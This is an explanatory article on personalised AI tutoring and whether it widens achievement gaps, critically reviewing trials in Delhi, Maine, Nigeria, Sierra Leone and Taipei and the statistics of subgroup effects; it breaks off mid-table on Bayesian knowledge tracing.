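# Personalised AI tutoring and its unequal benefits for different learners

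## What personalised AI tutoring is and how unequal benefit is measured

Personalised AI tutoring uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language, to teach one learner at a time. An AI tutor helps with a task through dialogue, usually by giving hints and asking questions, and adapts its help using data about the learner. Its promoters hope it will do much of what a human tutor does at a fraction of the price. Good one-to-one tutoring produces some of the largest gains known in education, but an intensive programme often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

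It is harder to say whether cheap tutoring would narrow achievement gaps, which are differences in average scores between groups of learners. Learners from poor families may have the most to gain from individual help, since richer families can already buy it. But learners from poor families may also use the tutor less, benefit less from each hour, or receive worse help from it.

### What a tutor can adapt

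The oldest kind of personalisation is choosing the next problem. Mindspark, a program from the Indian firm Educational Initiatives, opens with a diagnostic test and then selects new material after every activity, regardless of the student's grade. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied it in Delhi, where the attainment of students in the same grade typically spanned five or six grade levels. A lesson from the grade's textbook would be too hard for most of them. Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects, can instead import a student's scores from a standardised maths test and set exercises at that level. More elaborate algorithms revise their choice as the student answers, and one in Taipei helped beginners most.

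A tutor can also adapt how it responds. Earlier software marked an answer wrong and showed a prewritten hint for that problem, and the better programs sorted errors into types and gave each type its own remedial exercise. A language model writes a new reply each time, so it can address the particular step that went wrong or answer questions students phrase in their own words. It adapts to what the student types, so a student who writes only "I'm stuck" gives it little to work with.

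AI tutors can also tailor their teaching to who the learner is. A tutor might explain photosynthesis in shorter sentences for a student who is still learning English, describe a diagram aloud for a blind student, or set a word problem at a cricket match for a student in Mumbai. Data about the learner may come from school records, which often list special-education status or eligibility for free meals, or from a profile the learner fills in. A tutor may also infer gender, race or origin from hints such as a name or dialect.

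Adapting to what a learner knows is quite different from adapting to identity or need. An estimate of knowledge is based on the learner's own work, so the next few answers will tend to correct it if it is wrong. A student's algebra answers won't correct an assumption that girls prefer encouragement to criticism. Stated needs fall between knowledge and identity. A student who tells the tutor they use a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) has given it definite information about what will work, but a student's race doesn't indicate which explanation of fractions they need.

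### Three routes to inequality

Unequal uptake is the most familiar route to unequal benefit. Uptake means whether, how much and in what way learners use a tutor they have been given, and it depends first on having a device. *Education Technology* (Escueta, Quan and colleagues, 2017) cites US figures in which 98 percent of children in households with incomes above $100,000 had a computer at home, compared with 67 percent in households below $25,000. It also describes a "digital-use divide", in which disadvantaged students can reach the technology but lack the guidance to use it productively. Even with free access, use is low on learning platforms that schools merely make available, and the students who need help least account for much of it, a pattern that one researcher called the "5 percent problem".

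Two learners can also put in the same hours and learn different amounts. This is differential benefit, and it can favour either weaker or stronger students. A student who lacks the knowledge to follow a hint can't use it, while one who already gets everything right has little to learn from it. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier estimates in which weaker students appear to learn less from an hour of practice on Khan Academy.

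Finally, the material itself may be worse for some learners. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) describes research in which language models associate names, dialects and other markers of identity with particular traits and occupations. In one example, prompts with male names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female names. Researchers look for this with an audit, in which they give a model the same task several times, change only the description of the learner, and compare the outputs. Because an audit involves no students, it is cheap and can cover many groups, but it cannot measure how much less anyone learns from the poorer version.

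### How trials measure a gain

Students who choose to use a tutor are often more motivated than those who do not, so comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tutor with the effect of motivation. A randomised trial avoids this by deciding at random which students get the tutor. With enough students, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tutor.

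Researchers usually express those differences in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores among learners. If scores on a test typically lie about 20 points from the average, a gain of 4 points is 0.20 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. According to Escueta and colleagues, education economists tend to regard an effect below 0.10 SD as small, 0.10 to 0.25 as encouraging, 0.25 to 0.40 as large, and above 0.40 as very large. These are rules of thumb, and a low-cost program with a small effect may still be worth having.

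A trial can measure the effect of being assigned a tutor, whether or not the student uses it (the intent-to-treat effect), or the effect of actually using it. In the Delhi trial, Muralidharan and colleagues recruited 619 students and gave about half of them, by lottery, a voucher for free after-school sessions with Mindspark. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.36 SD higher in maths than the losers. This is an intent-to-treat effect because it includes winners who stayed away. Average attendance among the winners was 58 percent.

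To estimate the effect of attending, the researchers set the extra score that winning produced against the extra attendance that it produced. Each additional day came out at 0.0065 SD, which makes 0.59 SD for 90 days. The larger figure needs more assumptions. Winning must affect scores only through attendance, each day must add about the same amount, and the students who came must be a fair guide to those who did not. (Nobody in the trial attended for more than 86 days, so the estimate also reaches slightly past the data.)

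A tutor could help every student who uses it equally and still widen the gap between two groups because one group uses it more. The intent-to-treat effect reflects this difference in use, but the effect on users alone does not.

### When everyone gains and the gap widens

Researchers who want to know whether a tutor helps one group more than another usually fit a model of this form:

Y = a + bT + cX + d(T × X)

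Y is the student's final test score. T is 1 for students who were assigned the tutor and 0 for the rest. X marks the group, say 1 for students whose earlier scores were above the median and 0 for the others. a is the average score of the lower group without the tutor, b is what the tutor adds to that average, and c is the gap between the groups without the tutor. d, the interaction, is how much more the higher group gains from the tutor than the lower group does, and it is negative if the higher group gains less. The higher group's total gain is b + d, and the gap between the groups with the tutor is c + d.

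Take an invented case with a = 40, b = 4, c = 20 and d = 3.

| Group | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earlier scores (X = 0) | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Higher earlier scores (X = 1) | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| Gap | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Everyone is better off, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 23. A report that gave only the average gain, 5.5 points if the groups are of equal size, would not show that the gap had widened. With X coded as 0 and 1, b is the effect for the lower group only. Reading it as the average effect is a common mistake that would also hide the wider gap.

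Readers cannot tell from the table why the gap grew. Suppose each hour with the tutor raises anyone's score by a tenth of a point, and the lower group used it for 40 hours and the higher group for 70. The gains are then 4 and 7 points, and the whole difference comes from uptake. But the gains could also be the same if both groups used the tutor for 50 hours and the higher group learned more per hour, or if the tutor gave the lower group less detailed explanations. Distinguishing these causes requires records of use and an audit of the explanations.

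The interaction compares the groups' absolute gains, in points or SD. One can instead compare each group's gain with what it would have learned without the tutoring, and this may change which group appears to gain more.

### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

A trial big enough to show that a tutor works is usually much too small to show which students it helps most. Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose a trial has N students, half of them are given the tutor, and each half contains equal numbers from two groups. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 students. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws the estimate off, is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of scores. The interaction is the difference between the tutor's effects on the two groups. Estimating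 it takes four averages, each over only N/4 students, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many students. That would be enough if the interaction were as large as the average effect. Gelman thinks it more reasonable to expect an interaction about half as large, with the treatment working somewhat better in one group than in the other. With half the size and twice the standard error, the interaction has a quarter of the average effect's signal-to-noise ratio, so estimating it equally well takes 16 times as many students. This factor depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If the treatment does nothing in one group, the interaction is twice the average effect and takes no more students to estimate.

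If scores in the invented case above have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, a trial would need about 415 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average gain of 5.5 points. This chance of detecting a real effect is called the trial's power, and 80 percent is the customary level. Detecting the 3-point widening of the gap with the same power would take nearly 5,600 students.

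Small trials therefore miss most real differences and exaggerate those they detect. Under Gelman's assumptions, a trial with 80 percent power for the average effect has 10 percent power for the interaction, and interactions that reach statistical significance (the usual threshold for ruling out chance) are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) simulated a more favourable case, in which the interaction is as large as the overall effect, and found that a trial with 80 percent power for the overall effect still had only 29 percent power for the interaction.

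To find out whether a tutor helps one group more than another, a study should test the difference between their gains directly. Suppose a tutor raises boys' scores by 0.20 SD and girls' by 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the boys' gain is statistically significant, so a headline might report that the tutor works only for boys. But the difference between the gains is 0.08 SD with a standard error of about 0.11, which chance could easily produce. The statistics blog Data Colada counts comparing separate significance tests among the reasons so many studies seem to find interactions. Brookes and colleagues found that, depending on the design, between 7 and 64 percent of their simulated trials showed a significant effect in only one subgroup.

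The opposite error is to read a non-significant interaction as proof that a tutor benefits everyone equally. Muralidharan and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect of Mindspark by gender, household wealth or earlier scores, and concluded that it was equally effective for all students. For 619 students split into two equal groups, Gelman's formula gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.16 SD, which means a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 SD. Adjusting for earlier scores, as they did, narrows the margin, but the study could still easily miss a difference of 0.1 SD. Gains that looked similar across the full range of earlier scores also support their conclusion. To show equality, though, researchers would have to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the data exclude it.

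### Computer-assisted learning before language models

Software that teaches or drills a particular skill is decades old, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than they have tested AI tutors. Oreopoulos and Low report that experiments with maths practice software generally find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Escueta and colleagues collected 29 randomised trials from developed countries, of which eight showed no effect and one showed a negative effect. Most of the successes were in maths, and the few trials of reading software were less encouraging. In a trial across eight American states, Cognitive Tutor, a full maths curriculum built around a computer tutor, had no effect in its first year but an effect of 0.20 SD in its second.

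Handing out computers without a plan for teaching did much less. A Romanian programme that helped poor families buy a computer improved children's computer skills but lowered their school grades. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found gains of 0.1 to 0.2 SD from software that let students work through their grade's material at their own pace, and the largest gains from software that also adjusted the material to the student's level.

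The clearest case of weaker students gaining more is ASSISTments, a free online homework platform. In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) tested it with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 schools in Maine. Teachers still chose the homework, mostly from their usual textbooks. The software showed students immediately whether their answers were right, offered hints, and sent teachers a table of each student's wrong answers. Students used it for an average of 14 hours over the year. Scores on a standardised test rose by 0.18 SD overall, by 0.29 SD among students at or below the median on earlier maths scores, and by 0.12 SD among those above it. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

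That result is more trustworthy than most subgroup findings because the difference between the groups was nearly as large as the average effect. Stronger and weaker students also attended the same schools, so differences in school quality largely cancelled out. However, these schools had help that many others would lack. Teachers had days of training and visits from a coach, and the state gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. The study also cannot separate the effect of the hints from the effect of what teachers did with their tables.

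Mindspark, which researchers often cite as a second such case, is one only in relative terms. In the control group, the bottom third of students made no measurable progress in either maths or Hindi during the study, while the top third improved. The vouchers added about the same amount to the learning of weak and strong students. For the weakest, that gain was very large relative to what they would otherwise have learned, but the gap between them and the strongest stayed about the same as it would have been without the program.

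The measured benefit also depended on the choice of test. In maths, students improved only on questions below their grade level, because the software had assessed them as working at that level and taught them accordingly. Their marks in the school maths exam did not rise significantly, so a researcher who looked only at the exam would have concluded that the program did nothing for maths. A pupil who needs the exam to get into the next school might reasonably conclude the same.

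Part of the effect may also have come from the teaching assistants, who taught for half of each 90-minute session. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt this, because another trial in Delhi at about the same time gave students of similar age longer after-school group lessons, at grade level and without software, and found no effect on test scores after a year.

Other researchers argue, in contrast, that new educational technology tends to favour learners who are already ahead. Ceci and Papierno (2005), in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing*, argued more generally that many interventions help disadvantaged children when offered only to them, but widen the gap when offered to everyone, because advantaged children gain even more. Tawfik, Reeves and Stich (2016) applied this argument to technology in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Educational Technology on Social Inequality*. Free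 online university courses were supposed to open higher education to people shut out of it, but drew mostly participants who already had an education and a job. In a digital storytelling project in Bhutan, the students with the best English were more likely to be picked to lead the work, so they got more of the practice. Schools in poor areas often get the equipment without the teacher training that would make it useful.

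Tawfik and colleagues do not claim that technology always widens gaps between learners, and some of their examples show the opposite. An electronic storybook in Israel improved early literacy more among kindergarten children from low-income families than among middle-class children. Their survey covers selected studies with very different designs, so it shows that technology sometimes widens gaps and suggests how, but gives little indication of how often.

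ASSISTments does not fit the general argument well, because it went to every seventh-grader in the schools that received it and the weaker students gained more. Teachers assigned it as homework, students already had laptops, and they got feedback without having to ask. Many AI tutors, by contrast, respond only after the student starts a conversation.

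## Nigeria and Sierra Leone: two trials in which stronger students gained more

In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, researchers tested AI tutors in sessions organised by teachers. The teachers scheduled the sessions, chose the topic, supplied a first message to type and walked around the room while students worked in pairs. Because students did not have to open the tutor on their own initiative, this setup removes much of the inequality that arises when some learners barely use a tutor. In both trials, students with the tutor learned more on average, but those who started ahead gained the most.

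### An after-school English programme in Benin City

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 stayed after school for 90 minutes twice a week, for six weeks in June and July 2024, to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They worked two to a computer, with about 30 students in the room. Each session covered one topic from the national curriculum. The teacher supplied an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, to use names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria, and to make students think instead of giving them answers. The pairs then typed whatever they liked, while the teacher kept them on task without lecturing.

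All first-year senior students in the nine schools could apply, and 52 percent did. A lottery gave places to 657 of them and turned away 671, who had only their normal lessons. The winners therefore got extra hours of English as well as a chatbot. They spent an average of 13 hours in the sessions, according to the World Bank blog post *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*. In the post, three of the researchers say they cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the teachers, prompts and classmates. They still believe the chatbot was central, because other tutoring programmes in the region tend to have much smaller effects.

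On a test at the end, the winners scored 0.31 SD higher than the losers. The test mixed English with questions about AI and basic digital concepts, which the losers had less chance to learn. The difference was 0.24 SD on the English questions alone and 0.21 SD on the ordinary end-of-term English exam, which covered the whole year's work. De Simone and colleagues equate the 0.31 with two years of normal schooling, which implies that students normally gain only about 0.16 SD in a year. The comparison therefore reflects slow progress in Nigerian schools as much as the programme's effect.

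Only 422 of the 657 lottery winners (64 percent) and 337 of the 671 losers (50 percent) took the final test. A lottery creates similar groups, but they may not stay similar if different kinds of students drop out of each. Losers had less reason to turn up for a test tied to a programme they had missed, and those who came anyway may have been unusual. Among the students who took the test, winners had scored about 0.1 SD higher than losers in exams before the programme began, a difference the researchers adjusted for.

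They also used a method called Lee bounds to calculate how far the dropouts could have distorted the result. They removed the best-scoring students from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share, then compared the averages. They then did the same with the worst-scoring students instead. The true effect should lie between the two results, which were 0.255 and 0.327 SD.

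That range is surprisingly narrow. Based on the lottery numbers, equalising the losses would mean removing about 22 percent of the winners who took the test. Removing the top 22 percent of a bell-shaped distribution lowers its average by more than a third of an SD, so the two bounds should lie roughly 0.7 SD apart, with the lower one near zero. Perhaps the calculation started from a smaller group with more even losses, but the paper does not describe one. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) have since released the data and code in *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, and a World Bank team re-ran them and got the same results. This confirms the arithmetic but does not settle whether the dropouts biased the comparison.

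### Who gained in Nigeria

De Simone and colleagues estimated three interactions, each in a separate model. The effect of winning a place was 0.151 SD larger for each additional SD a student had scored on the previous term's exam. A student with an average exam score gained 0.31 SD, so the predicted gain is 0.46 SD for a student one SD above average and 0.16 SD for one SD below. The lower figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so the estimate is consistent with no gain for weaker students.

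The researchers nonetheless write that the programme helped students at every level of earlier performance. They base this partly on quantile regressions, which compare low scorers among the winners with low scorers among the losers, and do the same at each higher level of final scores. But students who scored low on the final test did not necessarily begin behind, so this comparison cannot show how much the students who began behind gained.

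Better-off students also gained more. The researchers measured socio-economic status with an index based on possessions such as computers and phones, an internet connection, a place to study at home, and parents' education. The effect was 0.113 SD larger for each additional point on the index. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, one SD of the index is about 1.4 points. The gain would therefore be about 0.15 SD for a student one SD below average on the index and 0.46 SD for a student one SD above.

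The largest interaction, 0.420 SD, was with being female. In that model, girls gained 0.38 SD from the programme and boys lost 0.04. Without the programme, girls scored 0.29 SD below boys with similar earlier results. Adding the 0.42 SD interaction puts girls 0.13 SD ahead with the programme, which is the basis for the claim that they caught up. All of these figures are very uncertain. Only about 165 of the students who took the test were boys, so the programme's effect on them could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 0.4 SD to a gain of 0.3. The girls' deficit of 0.29 SD has a standard error just as large.

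More seriously, the difference may have little to do with gender. The researchers warn that it appears to depend on one girls-only school, which had performed worse than the others before the programme. In their model, they allow each school its own average score but assume that the programme worked equally well in every school, apart from the difference between girls and boys. If it worked unusually well in a girls-only school, perhaps because the teachers were keen or the electricity was reliable, the extra gain would appear in the model as an effect of being female. Comparing girls with boys within mixed schools would avoid this, but the paper contains no such comparison.

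One school had a large influence on the overall result. The researchers repeated their main analysis nine times, leaving out a different school each time. In eight cases the effect stayed between 0.29 and 0.36 SD. Without Idia College, which supplied 219 of the 759 students who took the test, it fell to 0.156 SD and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample, which would make the estimate less precise but does not explain why it halved. For the average to fall so far, the effect inside Idia must have been around 0.6 SD, about four times the effect elsewhere. The paper does not identify Idia as the girls-only school or report the gender interaction with Idia left out. If Idia is that school, much of the programme's success and most of its apparent benefit to girls may come from there.

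The researchers estimated all three interactions on the combined score, so richer students may have pulled ahead partly on questions about computers rather than English. The paper mentions no preregistered plan for which groups to compare. Each interaction is significant at the 5 percent level, but at most the socio-economic one would remain so under the stricter threshold that three tests call for.

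### How the girls' result spread

Public accounts of the programme reported the girls' result without the warning. In *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a World Bank blog post published before the paper, three of the researchers presented the girls' larger gain as a sign of the programme's "potential to bridge gender gaps in learning". They added that it had benefited all students, "not just the highest achievers", but did not mention that the highest achievers had gained the most, or that better-off students had gained more than poorer ones.

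The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that girls had made great progress and were catching up. In June 2026, a year after the paper and its warning were published, Nairametrics' *Why Nigerian universities are grading AI in the classroom all wrong* (2026) still said that the girls "caught up". The paper's abstract may have contributed to this claim, because it lists female students among those with the largest effects but doesn't mention the girls-only school. A school system that believed the claim might expect a chatbot to close its gender gap, based on what may have happened in one school.

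### Maths lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone the AI tutor replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gains. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Google makes the tutor. Fab AI, which works on technology for the learners furthest behind, led the evaluation, and a separate firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used the tutor.

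The researchers randomly assigned 48 whole classrooms to two groups. Within each school and grade, about half of the classrooms used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that responds with questions and hints instead of solutions. The other classrooms continued with their normal lessons. All the teachers received the same one-day training, and many taught classes in both groups.

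In a lesson with Gemini, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed what it had learned, and the teacher summed up. One student in each pair typed while the other took notes and helped with the thinking, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Each school also had a field monitor, which few schools outside a trial would have, to charge the devices and deal with technical faults.

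Over about eight weeks in late 2025, 69 percent of the students in the Gemini classes reached the target of 12 hours, and the average class did about 15. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) contrasts this with the "5 percent problem" of voluntary learning software. But these students had scheduled lessons, so the figure reflects attendance and the teachers' commitment more than the students' own choice.

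Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from almost nothing (0.027) to a very large gain (0.488). It is wide because students in the same class share a teacher, a room and an internet connection, so 1,763 students in 48 classrooms provide much less information than 1,763 students sampled individually. The trial's entry in a public registry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), had put the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect at 0.257 SD, almost exactly the size of the effect it found.

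The estimate also depends somewhat on the method. By chance, the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and without an adjustment for earlier scores the effect is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Comparing how much each group improved gives 0.317 SD. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the fuller of two analysis plans for the trial, named the unadjusted and adjusted figures as joint main results and called for any divergence between them to be discussed. *Teaching with Gemini* gives only the adjusted figure in its summary and puts the unadjusted one in an appendix. The figures are close enough that this hardly affects the conclusions. Dropout is also much less of a worry than in Nigeria, since 93 percent of the students tested at the start in the Gemini classes took the final test, as did 91 percent in the other classes.

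### A widening gap, worked through

Students who were better at maths to begin with gained more from Gemini. The researchers used the same kind of model as in the invented example in the previous section, but with each student's starting score in place of a division into two groups. Leaving aside differences between schools and grades, and small adjustments, their estimates give

Final score = 0.250T + 0.187B + 0.195(T × B)

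T again marks the students who had the tutor, and B is the student's maths score before the trial, in SD above or below the average. Zero is the final score of an average student who had ordinary lessons. For a student who started one SD below average, B is −1, so the effect of Gemini is 0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 SD. For a student who started one SD above average, the effect is 0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445 SD, about eight times as large.

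| Maths score before the trial | Final score, ordinary lessons | Final score, Gemini lessons | Gain from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.187 | −0.132 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 SD above average | 0.187 | 0.632 | 0.445 |
| Gap between top and bottom rows | 0.374 | 0.764 | 0.390 |

The gap between the weaker and the stronger student is about twice as large with Gemini as without it. In the same calculation for Nigeria, using exam scores from the previous term, the gap is 0.79 SD without Copilot and 1.09 SD with it.

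Two students who began 2 SD apart ended only 0.374 SD apart after ordinary lessons, but they converged less than those figures suggest. Students who do very badly on a multiple-choice test have often been unlucky and tend to score closer to the average the next time, while very high scorers tend to slip back. The model also excludes differences between schools and grades, which account for part of the original gap. Both effects shrink the gap in the Gemini column too, so comparing the two columns is more informative than comparing either with the starting gap.

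The interaction of 0.195 has a confidence interval from 0.074 to 0.315, so Gemini widened the gap in the table by between 0.15 and 0.63 SD. The weaker student's gain is also uncertain, and could be anything from a loss of about 0.2 SD to a gain of 0.3 SD. Taken literally, the linear model predicts that students who started more than 1.28 SD below average, roughly one in 15, would have done better with ordinary lessons. But a linear model is least reliable at the extremes, and the trial had too few such students to check this prediction.

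Google was eventually more open about this result than the World Bank had been about its own. An early announcement, Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, reported the average gain and a larger gain of 0.38 SD for students who reached 12 hours, but omitted the difference in gains between stronger and weaker students. Ghahramani later acknowledged this difference as a challenge that the trial had revealed. *Teaching with Gemini* calls it "a common pattern in educational technology" and cites Tawfik and colleagues, whose survey cannot show how common it is.

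### Grade, gender and reading

The largest difference in Sierra Leone was between grades. The estimated effect was 0.351 SD in grade 8 and −0.078 SD in grade 7. The slight loss in grade 7 was statistically significant, but that probably means little. The grade had only 16 classrooms, and the usual adjustment for students sharing a classroom tends to understate uncertainty when classrooms are few. The published standard error is 0.037, whereas the trial's planning assumptions imply about 0.16 for 16 classrooms. With an error of that size, the grade 7 result is compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

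The difference between the grades complicates the result for stronger students. Both grades took the same tests, and grade 8 students had studied maths for an extra year, so they probably scored higher at the start. If Gemini worked better in grade 8 for some unrelated reason, such as more settled classes, part of that advantage would appear in the model as an effect of high starting scores. The same could happen if Gemini worked better in stronger schools. Both are possible because Fab AI found that about 35 percent of the variation in starting scores lay between classrooms, most of it between schools and grades. A model with both interactions would help separate the two explanations, but *Teaching with Gemini* does not include one.

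Girls gained 0.083 SD more from Gemini than boys did, with a confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.27, so they may have gained a good deal more, the same, or somewhat less. In ordinary lessons, girls finished 0.315 SD behind boys with the same starting scores, so even if the estimate is exactly right, Gemini closed only about a quarter of that gap. The result doesn't support an effect on girls as large as the 0.42 SD in Nigeria, although the country, subject and age group differed. Students who were old for their grade gained about as much as the rest.

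Students with higher reading scores did not clearly gain more. The interaction was −0.027 per SD, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.09, so a strong advantage for better readers is unlikely. This is the most puzzling result, because Gemini teaches through text, mostly in English, and 11 of the 16 to 20 teachers in group interviews after the trial described weak reading and writing as an obstacle. The researchers still suspect that reading, motivation and digital skills were barriers that held weaker students back.

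They could still be right. Nine of the teachers described pairing a strong student with a weak one, and a poor reader paired with a good one can listen instead of reading. One teacher saw Gemini offer to explain the laws of indices in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, and then continue in Krio. Reading scores were also generally low, so even the better readers in the trial may have struggled with long replies. If nearly all the students read below the level a text-based tutor requires, small differences in reading will not predict who benefits, even though better reading might help them all.

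### Which comparisons the researchers had planned

Researchers who compare enough groups will find some differences by chance, so a comparison announced in advance deserves more trust than one chosen after seeing the data. The Sierra Leone team filed two plans. A short *Analysis Plan* listed comparisons by grade, English reading and the teacher's knowledge of maths, with a correction for testing several groups at once. The fuller plan from Fab AI was completed before the researchers could access the final test scores. It listed comparisons by English reading, grade, gender and age, and described them all as exploratory. It no longer included the teacher's knowledge of maths, and *Teaching with Gemini* contains no result for that comparison.

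Neither plan lists starting maths scores. The trial's main finding about inequality, that stronger students gained more than weaker ones, therefore came from an analysis the team had not announced in advance. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the trial as preregistered and does not mark this comparison as an exception.

The result is still worth taking seriously. Its p-value of 0.002 would survive a correction for all five student characteristics the researchers examined. Unplanned comparisons are suspect mainly because researchers may search for a favourable result, but this one reflects badly on the company that makes the tutor. De Simone and colleagues had also already found a difference in the same direction and of similar size, in another country and another subject. Neither result would be very convincing alone, but together they make it likely that stronger students really do gain more,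 at least in programmes organised like these.

Both plans included a comparison between the grades. The researchers had meant to analyse each grade separately but instead used a single model to test the difference directly. They explain this change, which is an improvement.

### Why stronger students may have gained more

De Simone and colleagues explain the smaller gains of poorer students by their unfamiliarity with computers, which many had hardly used before. In the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*, three of them describe how students spent the first weeks creating email and Copilot accounts and learning to use the computers. A student who needed two weeks to learn to type would lose a third of the six-week programme. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The index of socio-economic status includes owning a computer, so the researchers could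 not tell whether poorer students lacked practice with computers or something else that money buys. In Sierra Leone, the team asked students about their digital experience before the trial but published no comparison based on the answers. Only two teachers there mentioned poor computer skills as an obstacle.

Differences in attendance can explain very little of why some students gained more. In Nigeria, students with higher exam scores attended only about a third of a day more for each SD. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a day of attendance was worth 0.033 SD, so the extra attendance accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.151 SD by which stronger students gained more. The share is similarly small for better-off students. Girls attended almost two days fewer than boys because of which schools they went to, so attendance cannot explain why girls gained more.

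*Teaching with Gemini* does not compare how many hours stronger and weaker students in Sierra Leone spent in the programme. But each hour added about 0.016 SD, so stronger students would have needed about 12 extra hours for each SD of starting score to produce the interaction of 0.195 through extra time alone. A difference that large is hardly possible, because the programme averaged 15 hours and entire classes used Gemini together, so stronger students must have learned more in the same time.

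Differences in how well students could type and ask questions may explain part of the gap. Teachers in Sierra Leone described students who copied a question from the board with mistakes and got an unhelpful reply, or who could not phrase a question of their own. Three teachers complained that Gemini's replies were too long. One said that students called for help from every corner of the room, which would leave the teacher little time for each. Attempts to get a solution fell from about a quarter of exchanges in the first week to about 6 percent in the last, so students evidently learned to use the tutor differently. But students worked in pairs and passed the devices around, so the researchers could not match conversations to test scores. Nobody knows whether the weaker students asked worse questions or watched while a stronger partner did the thinking.

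A lack of earlier knowledge is the explanation that best fits the results from Sierra Leone. Gemini answered with a guiding question about three-quarters of the time and with a direct solution only 2 percent of the time. A guiding question helps students who know enough to work out the next step. One teacher said that some students did not know their times tables, and such students cannot get far with a hint about simplifying fractions. This would explain why starting scores in maths mattered but reading and age did not. It could also help explain the grade 8 result, since that year's curriculum revisits grade 7 topics, which the older students had already met. However, starting scores may also reflect motivation or confidence, which the trial cannot separate from knowledge.

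If earlier knowledge is the main reason, both programmes' choice of topics would have widened the gap. Copilot and Gemini could adapt their explanations to what a student typed, but the teacher set the topic for the whole class from the grade's curriculum. When Gemini moved on to other material, one teacher in Sierra Leone told students to type the day's topic again so that everyone would learn the same thing. In both trials, students who were years behind spent most of the time on grade-level work. Mindspark, in Delhi, set work at each student's own level, and weak and strong students gained about equally. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programmes differed in many other ways and neither African trial varied who chose the topic.

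## Taipei: adaptive choice of problems that helped beginners most

In Taipei, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an algorithm could help students by choosing what they work on next, a choice the African trials had left to the teacher. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, they describe giving a chatbot tutor to every student on a Python programming course. A randomly chosen half of the students did practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Students new to Python seemed to gain most from the algorithm, whereas in Nigeria and Sierra Leone the students who started ahead had gained most.

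### Estimating what a learner knows

Software that chooses problems needs a running estimate of what the learner knows. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from 1994 and is still the most widely used in working tutoring systems, according to *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024). The method treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks, and tracks the probability that the student has it. Its four parameters are the starting value of that probability, the chance of learning the skill from one problem, the chance of guessing the right answer without the skill, and the chance of slipping up despite having it.

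Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the chances of a guess and a slip are both 0.2, and the chance of learning from one problem is 0.1. The student then answers one question.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student has the skill | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Student lacks the skill | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Probability of having the skill, given the answer | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 |
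| After adding the chance of learning from the problem | 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.82 | 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.28 |

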